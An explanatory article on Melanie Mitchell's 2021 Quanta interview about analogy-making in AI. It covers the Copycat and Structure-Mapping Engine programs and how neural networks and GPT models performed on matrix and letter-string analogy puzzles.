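# John Pavlus's 2021 Quanta interview with Melanie Mitchell on analogy-making in AI

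## What Mitchell argued in the July 2021 interview

Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* is an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about what artificial intelligence lacks. The science journalist John Pavlus put the questions, and the online magazine published the conversation on 14 July 2021. Mitchell told him that AI systems cannot make analogies as people do, and that this goes a long way to explain why they fail in unfamiliar situations. She doubted that the field's dominant technology, the deep neural network, would pick up the ability from more data. (A deep neural network is a many-layered program that learns numerical associations from examples.)

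At the time of the interview, OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write fluent prose. It was a large language model, a deep neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, which introduced most of the public to such models, came out sixteen months later. Self-driving cars had not arrived as forecast, and Mitchell (2021) had reviewed the missed forecasts that spring in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Several carmakers had predicted self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk had promised over a million self-driving Teslas within twelve months.

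Mitchell came to AI after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* while teaching high-school mathematics in New York. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book is about how intelligence might arise from parts, such as neurons, that are not themselves intelligent. In the Quanta podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* (2021), she recalls that Hofstadter never answered the messages she left at his office, but picked up when she called at ten at night. He took her on, and they spent six years on Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters. By 2021 she was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and had just surveyed research on analogy-making in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Much of what she told Pavlus also appears in that survey.

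### Analogy, brittleness and meaning

Mitchell describes analogy as a way of understanding one situation by mapping it onto another that one already understands. This is more ordinary than the analogies many people know from exams, such as "shoe is to foot as glove is to ____." People do it constantly and seldom notice. In her example on Quanta Magazine's podcast, a friend complains of an argument with his wife about loading the dishwasher, and the listener replies that the same thing happened to her. The details of her experience differ, but she has carried the gist of his story over to her own life.

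Analogy in this sense drives abstraction, which Mitchell defines as extending a concept to new situations, including ones far removed from anything a person can see. The old and new situations share an essential structure, though they may have nothing in common on the surface.

Mitchell's first argument for why AI needs analogy-making was practical. A self-driving car cannot handle a situation slightly different from its training, whereas a human driver draws on analogies to past experience. This weakness is usually called brittleness. She had explained on the podcast that drivers will stop for a cinder block and may drive over a tumbleweed, but a car has trouble identifying what counts as an obstacle. Its engineers must set how certain the software has to be before it brakes. If they set the threshold too low, the car keeps stopping for nothing and other drivers run into the back of it,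 but if they set it too high, it may hit somebody. She also described a program from the AI company DeepMind that far outplayed people at Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program could no longer cope. In her view, it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle.

These cases show brittleness, but they don't show that analogy would fix it. A carmaker could keep adding unusual situations to the training data until few remained unfamiliar, and the car would brake more sensibly without making any analogies. Mitchell has to answer that new situations never run out, and she said roughly that on the podcast when she contrasted chess, which has fixed rules, with a world of seemingly infinite possibilities. It is an empirical question how much of that world a large enough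 training set can cover, and in 2021 nobody had tried it at the scale that followed.

Pavlus then asked about a phrase from Mitchell's earlier writing, the "barrier of meaning". In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) takes the phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through this barrier. It is the supposed divide between people, who actually understand the situations they meet, and machines, which do not. In the interview, Mitchell said that AI systems are brittle because they do not understand their data "in any humanlike sense". She added that understanding occurs through abstraction and analogy.

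If "understanding" just means coping with new situations, then saying that a system is brittle because it does not understand only describes the brittleness again. To avoid this problem, Mitchell names a mechanism, analogy, that researchers can look for and test. She told Pavlus that "understanding" is what Marvin Minsky called a "suitcase word", into which people pack many meanings. At a 2018 Santa Fe workshop on machine understanding, she and about thirty other researchers declined to define the term and instead listed things that go along with it. Abstraction and analogy shared one entry on that list, alongside others such as innate knowledge of objects, models of cause and effect, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. In the interview she made analogy central, mostly because the other abilities seemed to her to depend on it. She said this outright of prediction, common sense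 and the recall of useful memories.

Mitchell also described theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, as an analogy in which a person maps her own mind onto someone else's. One theory is that people have the intelligence they do because they must constantly do this. She said that some animals also carry past experience over to new cases, and that one might rank living things by how abstract their analogies can get.

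### The bridge example and the claims that follow

Mitchell explained why so few people in AI had worked on analogy. Early researchers wrote logic and rules by hand, she said, and their successors trained systems on huge numbers of examples, hoping that abstraction would come out of the statistics. This had not worked as well as they hoped. She said a network that has seen millions of pictures of bridges can probably recognise a new picture of a bridge over a river, but can never extend the concept to bridging the gender gap.

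Her survey lists more examples, including ant bridges, the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song and bridge loans. It also offers a better test of understanding than recognising the phrase. A person who has the concept can say what is on each side of a bridge across the gender gap, or use one leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. Knowing only that the words "bridge" and "gap" often occur together is little help with the second task.

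Pavlus asked whether neural networks would never learn to abstract. Mitchell mentioned two newer approaches: meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks to get better at learning new ones, and the fill-in-the-missing-word training behind GPT-3. Some people would say that such systems would get there with enough data, she said, "But I don't think so." She had leaned this way for years. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), which first ran in the New York Times in November 2018, she called for a step back from ever bigger networks and data collections. Her spring 2021 paper described the field rather than her own view, and said that researchers still debated the question.

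She also objected to how researchers were testing neural networks on analogy puzzles. She said a system that trains on thousands of puzzles has "already lost the battle", because the purpose of abstraction is to learn a rule or concept from a handful of examples, which is called few-shot learning. She liked the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test in which the solver infers from a few examples how one coloured grid becomes another. ARC draws on core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, space and number that people seem to have from birth or early infancy.

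Six of her statements are definite enough for later events to bear on them.

| What Mitchell said in 2021 | How firmly | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural networks cannot extend "bridge" to the gender gap | Flatly, with "never" | A network that handles fresh figurative bridges, beyond phrases in its training data |
| More data will not give systems like GPT-3 abstraction | As her opinion | A larger system of that kind that abstracts reliably |
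| Needing thousands of examples defeats the purpose | Flatly | Broad, transferable abstraction that grew out of such training |
| No system she had named could deal with ARC, for want of core knowledge | Flatly, about 2021 | Success on ARC by one of those approaches |
| Researchers must combine the existing approaches | "I do think" | One approach that gets there alone |
| Humanlike analogy needs some kind of body | As an intuition | A bodiless system that makes humanlike analogies |

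Mitchell's bridge claim concerned networks that learn from pictures. "Bridging the gender gap" is a stock phrase that a language model's training text will contain many times, so a correct explanation of it from such a model proves little. "Systems like that" could mean any system that began by predicting missing words, or only systems that do nothing else. The remark about thousands of examples is partly a definition of abstraction, so no experiment could refute all of it. It also leaves out a possible middle case, in which a system trains once on an enormous amount of general material and then learns an unfamiliar rule from two examples.

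### How Quanta presented her

The interview describes no system that Mitchell was training, despite its headline about her "training" AI to think with analogies. Copycat, the only program of hers that it discusses, did not learn its concepts. Mitchell writes that its builders constructed the network of concepts by hand, and she counts this among its limitations. She told Pavlus that the older analogy programs in general had largely left out learning.

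Below the headline, Quanta's editors wrote that digital minds will "never truly be like ours" until they can make analogies. This summarizes Mitchell's view fairly, but is firmer than her own wording. In the interview, she describes a "feeling" that solving brittleness will require meaning, and says she "thinks" analogy is key to understanding. The caption to the accompanying video makes a stronger claim than the line below the headline, saying that AI will never be truly "intelligent" without analogy. It also calls analogy "uniquely human", which Mitchell contradicts a few paragraphs later when she discusses animals. Mitchell does use absolute language herself, however, saying "never" in the bridge example.

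Pavlus asks Mitchell hard questions. He asks why a supposedly fundamental ability has been studied so little, points out that deep learning scales well, and asks why researchers can't snap existing methods together like Lego. But the interview includes no one who disagrees with her. Those who expect more data to be enough appear only as "some people", and her reply to them is five words long.

Three weeks earlier, Pavlus had written about researchers working on a closely related problem. His feature, Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* (2021), concerns image-recognition networks that must judge whether two shapes are identical. Matthew Ricci and colleagues at Brown University got a network to 75 per cent accuracy on new examples from one set of images, but accuracy fell when they enlarged the shapes or moved them apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski at Tübingen passed 90 per cent with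 a 50-layer network but did not test it outside that image set. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers at Bristol then found that thickening an outline from one pixel to two often reduced such networks' accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

All this supports Mitchell's complaint about brittleness, and Puebla drew a conclusion much like hers. But Funke warned against saying that such networks in general cannot learn the concept. Adam Santoro of DeepMind added that people had often drawn wrong conclusions about neural networks from an absence of evidence. The networks can in principle approximate any function, and the researcher's job is to find the conditions under which they learn the right one. This objection applies directly to the word "never", because the experiments of the time could show little more than that particular networks, after particular training, had not learned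 an abstract relation.

The interview does not include this objection. Scientific American also ran the piece, and that September the Computing Research Association's *Melanie Mitchell on the Importance of Training AI to Recognize Analogies* (2021) summarized it for computer scientists, describing analogy as "the key to success" and including no dissent. Pavlus has kept going back to Mitchell. She is the first person he calls in a first-person essay, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), but this time he also includes the views of Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who has little patience with the critics.

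### Whether a machine needs a body

Pavlus ended by asking whether an AI would need a body to make analogies as people do. Mitchell called the question very controversial. Her intuition was that it would, because some visual puzzles require thinking in three dimensions, which she said she could do because she had lived in the world and moved her head around. She did not know whether a machine would have to go through that stage, but thought it probably would.

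Mitchell's case for her intuition extends beyond visual puzzles to evidence she had collected from several fields in 2020. Brain areas for movement and for thought have surprisingly extensive connections. Children seem to grasp other people's goals only once they can reach for objects themselves. People describe friendliness as warmth and rejection as a cold shoulder. If abstract ideas are often analogies to physical experience, a system without that experience would lack the familiar side of the comparison. She conceded that these ideas remain controversial. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a Santa Fe workshop report, her point is that intelligence is hard to understand without viewing the kind of brain in question as part of a body in a particular environment. She does not think the body supplies some extra ingredient beyond the brain.

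*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) summarises an April 2022 workshop at which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued the other side. He cited drugs that temporarily paralyse patients but leave them fully conscious and their thinking largely intact. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome, some of whom have written books by blinking. So thought can continue with almost no bodily action. This is weaker evidence against Mitchell's position than it may seem, because her argument was about how the ability develops, and these patients had all spent years moving about in the world before they were paralysed.

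At the same workshop, Guy Dove, also a philosopher, raised a problem closer to the bridge example. If words get their meaning from the senses and movement, how do people talk so easily about a "body" of scientists or a "family" of technologies? Dove proposed that learning language, with its arbitrary links between sounds and meanings, teaches people to use symbols in this freer way. He meant language to work together with a body, but his account still gives language a large role in abstraction, and a system like GPT-3 has language. One participant objected that people who lose language often keep other kinds of thinking, and Dove granted that this was a difficulty for his account.

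In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Benjamin Riley published on 30 March 2026, Mitchell called herself agnostic on whether intelligence requires a body, but held that a body certainly makes learning more efficient. This claim is weaker than her 2021 intuition and concerns efficiency rather than necessity. One bodiless system that made humanlike analogies would refute the 2021 intuition, but it would not count against the later view if it had needed vastly more data than a child does.

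Mitchell has not entirely abandoned the idea that intelligence needs a body. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she granted that language holds an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, but still listed the lack of a body among the reasons why training on language alone will not be enough. The next month, on the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she recommended a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who trace even mathematical ideas to metaphor and think embodiment is important for understanding them.

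## How structure mapping and Copycat made analogies

Mitchell told Pavlus about two programs from the 1980s that made analogies without training on thousands of examples. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus and their colleagues built the Structure-Mapping Engine, and Mitchell built Copycat with Hofstadter. The two groups disagree about whether a program can first describe two situations and only then compare them.

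### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Gentner proposed in 1983 that people make analogies by matching relations rather than the things related. Gentner and Forbus (2025), in a review of four decades of work on the program, illustrate this with the sentences "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido in the first sentence corresponds to Fluffy in the second because both chase, and Fluffy in the first corresponds to Squeaky in the second because both are chased. The two Fluffys do not correspond to each other, even though they are identical.

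The engine dates from 1986 and does this matching on statements in a simple logical notation. Its best-known example compares the atom to the solar system. A cut-down version would look like this:

| Solar system | Atom |
| --- | --- |
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) |
| | attracts(electron, nucleus) |
| revolves-around(planet, sun) | revolves-around(electron, nucleus) |
| causes(attracts(sun, planet), revolves-around(planet, sun)) | |
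| yellow(sun) | |

The program first pairs statements that use the same relation. It pairs "attracts" in the solar system with both "attracts" statements in the atom, and "revolves-around" with "revolves-around". It then pairs the things that fill the same slots in those statements. These pairings can contradict each other at this stage. Here, the program pairs the sun with the nucleus in one case and with the electron in another.

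Next the program combines these pairs into the largest sets it can make without contradiction. Each item may have only one partner, and two statements may match only if the things inside them match. If the sun is paired with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, both relations fit. If the sun is paired with the electron, only one "attracts" statement fits, because the atom's description doesn't include the nucleus revolving around the electron.

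The program then scores the sets and picks the larger one. It can also transfer knowledge from the solar system to the atom. The solar system's "causes" statement has no counterpart in the atom, so the program proposes that attraction makes the electron revolve around the nucleus. Someone or something else has to check this guess. The program doesn't transfer the sun's yellowness because it isn't connected to the relations that matched.

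In Gentner's theory, a match also scores higher when its relations form a connected system than when they are isolated facts. The 2025 review illustrates this with water flowing from a beaker to a vial and heat flowing from warm coffee to an ice cube. The beaker has both higher pressure and a greater diameter than the vial, and either could match the coffee's higher temperature. The program matches pressure with temperature because the pressure difference causes the water to flow, while the difference in diameter doesn't explain the flow. It then infers that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

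Mitchell agrees that people prefer such systematic analogies. She also describes the engine's success on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver picks one of eight figures to complete a three-by-three grid. Andrew Lovett and colleagues combined the engine with CogSketch, a program that describes shapes and their positions in logical statements. The engine compared neighbouring images to find what changed along each row, then compared the top two rows to find the pattern they shared. It then tried each answer in the third row. The system solved 56 of the 60 problems on the standard test, which Gentner and Forbus place at the 61st percentile of human performance.

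The system needed no training problems, unlike the neural networks later used on similar puzzles. But people had already divided the images into objects, and the programmers had supplied a list of possible changes, such as a shape being added or deformed. The score is therefore good evidence that matching relations can solve such problems once something has picked out the right objects and relations. Copycat's builders wanted to explain how a program should pick them out.

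### How Copycat worked

Copycat solves letter-string analogies such as "abc changes to abd; what does pqrs change to?" Hofstadter devised them as miniature situations with objects, relations and an event. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) explain that the step from one letter to its successor represents any relationship in the world, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of". They left out the letters' shapes and sounds, and the words they might spell.

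The harder puzzles require conceptual slippage, letting one concept stand in for a related one so that two situations match. Slippage needs a reason. Nobody would answer "abc changes to abd; what does ijk change to?" with hjk, which needlessly swaps left for right and forwards for backwards. In other puzzles, such as the xyz one below, the same swaps produce the most satisfying answer. Copycat was an attempt to model how a mind tells these cases apart.

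The program's permanent knowledge is a network of roughly 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links between concepts have lengths, and the shorter the link, the more easily the program substitutes one concept for the other. These lengths change during a run. If the program identifies "opposite" as relevant to a puzzle, the links between left and right and between successor and predecessor both shrink.

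Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave every concept a fixed "depth", a measure of how far it is from the surface of a situation. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts resist slipping and stay active longer once the program has found a use for them. The idea is that good analogies preserve what is deep and let superficial details change.

A workspace holds the three strings and what the program has worked out about them. At the start it contains little more than the letters and which of them are at the ends. Small perceptual agents called codelets, each a piece of code, add the rest. One codelet may check whether two neighbouring letters are related, another may estimate how useful a bond between them would be, and another may build it. Others group letters, link a letter in one string to its counterpart in another, or remove something built earlier.

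The program picks the next agent at random from a pool, favoring those with higher urgency, rather than following a central plan. When agents find a successor relation, the concept "successor" becomes active and adds agents to the pool that look for more successor relations. Links between the strings form while the groups inside each string are still forming, and either can change the other. This is what Mitchell means when she says Copycat interleaves building a representation with mapping it.

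### Temperature

A number called temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100 and falls as the program builds structures that are strong and fit together, but rises again if they collapse. In Hofstadter and Mitchell's example, an agent chooses between two objects, A and B, and A is exactly twice as salient, meaning it has twice the claim on the agent's attention. At a middling temperature, the agent is twice as likely to choose A. At a very high temperature the odds are nearly even, and at a very low one they favour A by much more than two to one.

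Raising each salience to a power that grows as the temperature falls would have this effect. Mitchell's 1993 book on Copycat gives the program's actual formulas, but some round figures show how such a rule behaves:

| Temperature | Power (for illustration) | Weights of A and B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | ½ | 1.41 and 1 | 59% |
| Middling | 1 | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| Low | 4 | 16 and 1 | 94% |

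Early in a run, Copycat has poor information for choosing between ideas, so it makes sense to explore widely. In 1989, Mitchell and Hofstadter's *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* compared this to playing two slot machines with unknown odds, where the best strategy is to keep trying both but favour the better-looking one exponentially more as evidence accumulates. Copycat never rules out an unpromising idea entirely, so it can still try one when the obvious idea fails.

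### Three puzzles that begin with abc

Agents find that both abc and pqrs run forwards through the alphabet, and they link c to s because each is the rightmost letter. The program describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and applying this obvious rule to pqrs gives pqrt without any concept having to slip. A very literal solver could answer pqrd because the last letter became a d, but few people find that kind of answer convincing.

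The same rule, applied literally to ppqqrrss, gives ppqqrrst, which breaks up a pair. Copycat quickly bonds identical neighbours, so it tends to form four groups, pp, qq, rr and ss. These groups follow alphabetical order, as the letters of abc do. If the program links c to the whole group ss, "letter" slips to "group" and the rule becomes "replace the rightmost group by its successor", which gives ppqqrrtt.

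Because of the randomness, Copycat doesn't always get that far. A later Python version, fargonauts' *Copycat*, includes sample results from ten runs on the slightly shorter string ppqqrr. Six runs produced ppqqss, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and four produced the more literal ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3. A lower final temperature means the program found a more coherent set of structures, so the temperature also serves as a rough rating of the answer.

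The string xyz is harder because z has no successor. Many people go back to the start of the alphabet and answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out by making the alphabet stop at z. They wanted to see what the program would do when its first interpretation of the puzzle failed. Mitchell and Hofstadter's 1989 paper describes one run in detail.

The run begins much like the one for pqrs. The program links c to z and reads both strings as running forwards, and the temperature drops from 100 to 76, then 71, then almost to zero. The program then tries to replace z with its successor and fails. The temperature jumps back to 100 and existing structures start to break. Because z caused the failure, the concept of z becomes highly active and activates "last letter of the alphabet", which activates "first letter of the alphabet".

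This makes a new link possible between the a of abc and the z of xyz. To make it, the program lets "first" slip to "last" and "leftmost" slip to "rightmost". It then starts reading xyz backwards, from z down to x, and the temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz. The program has changed its description of xyz because of a link it made to abc, which it couldn't have done if the description were fixed.

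Most runs did not go this way. In 1989 Mitchell and Hofstadter reported that the program produced wyz only rarely, without giving counts, and that three other answers were more common:

| Answer to xyz | How it comes about | How often, in 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d | More often than wyz |
| xyz | Replace every c by d; there are none | More often than wyz |
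| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor | More often than wyz |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor | Rarely |
| xya | Treat a as the successor of z | Excluded |

In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) published results from about 650 Copycat runs on another puzzle, in which abc changes to abd and the solver must change mrrjjj in the same way. Most people answer mrrkkk, which was also Copycat's most frequent answer, with an average final temperature of 42. A subtler answer is mrrjjjj, which comes from noticing that the groups of letters have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and changing the 3 to 4. Its average final temperature was 14, by far the lowest of the program's nine answers.

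Copycat could therefore find a subtle answer and rate it highly, but it did not find one reliably. Its builders did not intend its answer frequencies to match people's. Still, the wyz run shows that a program can drop its first reading of a situation and find a better one using only general mechanisms and a small set of concepts.

### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

Mitchell's main objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine is that it starts from descriptions somebody else has made. She told Quanta Magazine that the words in those descriptions mean nothing to the program. It can match a planet that "revolves around" the sun with an electron that "revolves around" the nucleus, but it doesn't understand what revolving is.

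Her survey adds that real situations do not divide neatly into objects, properties and relations. "Bridge" could be a property of the Golden Gate, an object, or a relation between the Golden Gate, San Francisco and Marin County. When Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders, the bridge was more like a relation between two things. The engine would not match a two-part relation with a three-part one, so whoever writes the descriptions can determine in advance whether it finds the analogy.

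Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French had made an earlier version of this criticism in 1992, when they argued that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle. Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, and biologists have learned a great deal by studying them as distinct systems.

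Their best example was Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses the engine to learn physics. In one test it received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water. It had no concept of heat flow to explain this, so it searched its memory and found a case of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. The engine matched the two cases, and Phineas proposed a new process that equalizes temperatures as liquid flow equalizes pressures. It then used its general knowledge to work out what the process needed, such as a path for the heat to flow along. When that knowledge was not enough, it used the engine to make more comparisons. Finally, it tested the theory against the original observation.

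Forbus and colleagues also discussed an experiment in which people compared drawings of creatures with bumps on their hands. People said an ambiguous creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged one, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. This supports Hofstadter's view that comparing things can change how people see them. But a program could get the same result by describing the drawings roughly, comparing them, and then looking again.

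Phineas is good evidence against the claim that representation and mapping are inseparable in principle. Mitchell makes a narrower claim in the survey, which is that in the published examples another module does almost all the describing before the engine starts. How closely the two processes have to work together is still in dispute. Phineas revises its description between rounds of matching, while Copycat can revise a single bond or group at any moment. Neither program's success shows which approach is closer to what people do.

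Forbus and colleagues conceded that some of the engine's examples used labels such as "heat" and "water" with little knowledge attached to them. They said this was less true of the physics examples, where the program had rules about how liquids and heat behave. They also pointed out that Copycat represents only the identity and order of letters, so it would not detect that b and p have similar shapes. That seems right. Copycat's "successor" has more content than a bare word because it affects what the program does next, but the same is true of "flow" in Phineas. Neither program has any experience of what its symbols refer to.

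They made the same charge of hand-tailoring against Copycat, because its builders had chosen by hand which concepts could slip into which, and how easily. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the question is whether "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". If the Structure-Mapping Engine were given the order of the planets and the order of the alphabet, it could match the two and choose Mars. Copycat would need a link between "closer to the sun" and "earlier in the alphabet" before it started.

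According to the 2025 review, for the past two decades the engine has mostly worked on descriptions produced by other programs, including language and vision systems. This weakens the suspicion that researchers write descriptions to get the analogy they want. It does not fully answer Mitchell's objection, because these descriptions can still fix too early what counts as an object or a relation. The matching has also become less literal, so "Fido raced around after Fluffy" can match "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" if the program treats both as cases of pursuing.

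Mitchell also objected that the engine compares so many possible matches that it might not cope with large descriptions. Gentner and Forbus have the stronger case here, because the engine now starts with the best-scoring cluster of matches and adds others that are consistent with it, instead of trying every combination. The work grows only a little faster than the square of the description's size, though the engine may miss the best match.

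### What Copycat could not do

Mitchell acknowledges limits in her own program, including its hand-built concepts and its inability to learn. Every run starts from the same state, so solving xyz once doesn't help it solve xyz again. Hofstadter and Mitchell described the way its concepts adjust to a puzzle as a kind of learning, but those adjustments disappear when the run ends.

Copycat also doesn't have to recall either situation, because it receives both together. The friend who hears about an argument over a dishwasher has to recall her own argument first. Forbus and colleagues considered this a serious omission, and had written a separate program that searches a memory for similar cases before the engine compares them. That program reproduced a finding from psychology that people are mostly reminded of cases that look alike on the surface. So people may be good at seeing a deep analogy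 when given both situations, but much worse at thinking of one unprompted.

Mitchell calls the program's design and tuning complicated and "somewhat ad hoc". Its many settings interact, so it is hard to know how much of its behaviour comes from the theory and how much from the values its builders chose. Comparing the program with people could help settle this, but Forbus and colleagues described the results of Mitchell's first experiment as mixed.

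Copycat's largest problem was scale. Researchers have used its general design in programs for music and image recognition, but Mitchell told Pavlus that her group didn't know how to extend it from letters to the subjects people care about. Someone can write down all of the roughly 60 concepts needed for strings of letters, but nobody knows how to write such a list for a concept as open-ended as "bridge".

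## Neural networks on matrix and letter puzzles, 2018 to 2026

Neural networks avoid Copycat's scaling problem because they learn from examples, and nobody has to write down their concepts. But they need a great many examples, and the standard Raven's test has only 60 problems, so researchers had to write programs that generate similar ones for training. Mitchell complained in Quanta Magazine that in this kind of research, one team announces a high score on a dataset, another finds a statistical flaw in the data and publishes a new dataset, "and this goes on and on and on."

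### Raven's matrices and a shortcut

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind built each puzzle from one to four rules. A rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shade of the shapes increases steadily along the rows or columns. A program picks the remaining details at random and draws the grid.

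They trained several networks on 1.2 million of these puzzles and tested them on 200,000 others. A simple image-recognition network did only slightly better than a control network given only the eight possible answers. Their design, which compares the panels in pairs and scores each answer, got 63 per cent right, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. Two years later, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) raised this to 98 per cent in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*.

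Barrett and colleagues had anticipated the objection that so much practice defeats the purpose of the test. They noted that people, too, can spoil an intelligence test by learning tricks that work only on that test. So they controlled what the network practised on. In one version, no training puzzle had a rule about the colour of shapes, but every test puzzle did. In another, the network trained on the lower half of the range of sizes or shades and was tested on the upper half. It did well on new combinations of familiar rules, but badly when it had to apply a familiar relation to something unfamiliar. The second task is much closer to what Mitchell means by abstraction. The 63 per cent comes from the easiest version, in which training and test puzzles could use all the same rules.

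According to Mitchell's survey, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that the earlier puzzles were numerous but too much alike, so a network could do well by fitting the few kinds the program produced. They generated a more varied set of 70,000 puzzles, called RAVEN. The DeepMind design got 15 per cent right on RAVEN, the best network got 60 per cent, and college students got about 84 per cent. Comparing this score with its earlier one is a little unfair to the DeepMind design, because it trained on only 42,000 RAVEN puzzles, about a thirtieth as many as before.

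Then Hu and colleagues found a flaw in RAVEN itself. They trained a network on the eight answers alone, without the puzzle, and it still picked the right one about 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues had made each wrong answer by changing a single attribute of the right one. An invented set of answers shows how this gives the right one away:

| Answer | Shape | Shade | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
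| 1 | pentagon | black | large |
| 2 | pentagon | black | small |
| 3 | pentagon | black | medium |
| 4 | pentagon | grey | large |
| 5 | pentagon | white | large |
| 6 | square | black | large |
| 7 | circle | black | large |
| 8 | triangle | black | large |

Five of the eight answer choices are pentagons, six are black and six are large. A solver that picks the most common shape, color and size gets the large black pentagon, which is the right answer, without using the puzzle itself. Hu and colleagues published a corrected set, on which some earlier methods did much worse, and other teams began competing on the new set.

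The shortcut casts doubt on the high scores, though not every network may have used it. The DeepMind design could not have, because it scores each answer separately from the other seven, which may be partly why it did so badly on RAVEN.

This fits Mitchell's remark about training on thousands of examples. Her survey adds that the networks that did well on Raven's problems could not transfer the skill to any other task. But GPT-3 had never trained on sets of matrix puzzles like these, so her doubt about systems like it needs a different test.

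### GPT-3 on unfamiliar puzzles

Seventeen months after the interview, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3's answers to several kinds of analogy puzzle with those of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers did not train GPT-3 on the puzzles or show it solved examples.

For the matrices, they replaced Raven's shapes with digits. A simple grid might have the rows 2 3 4 and 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. They invented this format for the study, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of problem, although the best student got everything right. However, because the puzzles used digits, GPT-3 did not have to pick objects out of a picture. The Structure-Mapping Engine had also skipped that step, since it worked from hand-made descriptions.

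Another 57 students solved letter-string puzzles like Copycat's. The changes to the first string included replacing a letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled sequence. In harder puzzles, the second string also differed in kind from the first. For example, its letters were doubled or in reverse order. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students', and it tended to have trouble with the same types of puzzle. It also did well on a variant in which abc changes to abd and the solver has to change "cold cool warm" in the same way. The natural answer is "cold cool hot", which applies the idea of a successor to temperatures instead of letters.

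These results count against Mitchell's doubt. GPT-3 had learned mainly by predicting text, with some later training to respond well to requests, and it solved new analogy puzzles with no practice. But Webb and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 did worse on letter strings when they phrased the puzzle as an ordinary sentence. It was also clearly worse than 54 students at judging which of two stories was analogous to a third. When the stories had different characters and settings and shared only a pattern of cause and effect, its choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better on the stories in an early trial.

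### Altered alphabets

A language model might complete "ijkl" correctly because the ordinary alphabet appears so often in its training text, without having a general concept of a successor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tests this possibility with the same kinds of puzzle in invented alphabets.

One example uses the alphabet xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. If bfzt changes to bfzn, what does pdic change to? The letters b, f, z and t are consecutive in this alphabet, and n comes right after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with its successor. The letters p, d, i and c are also consecutive, and s follows c, so the answer is pdis. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer pdid, and one who simply changed the last letter to n would answer pdin.

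Lewis and Mitchell made 28 alphabets by moving 2 to 20 letters, and others from symbols such as punctuation marks. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 per cent correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell as the alphabets became stranger, and fell furthest with symbols. The gap was smaller on the hardest puzzles because nobody did well, with people getting 26 per cent right and GPT-4 20 per cent.

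GPT-4 was almost always right when Lewis and Mitchell asked it which letter came before or after another in an invented alphabet. It could find a successor when asked and still fail to use it in an analogy, so the models' errors did not come simply from misreading the alphabets.

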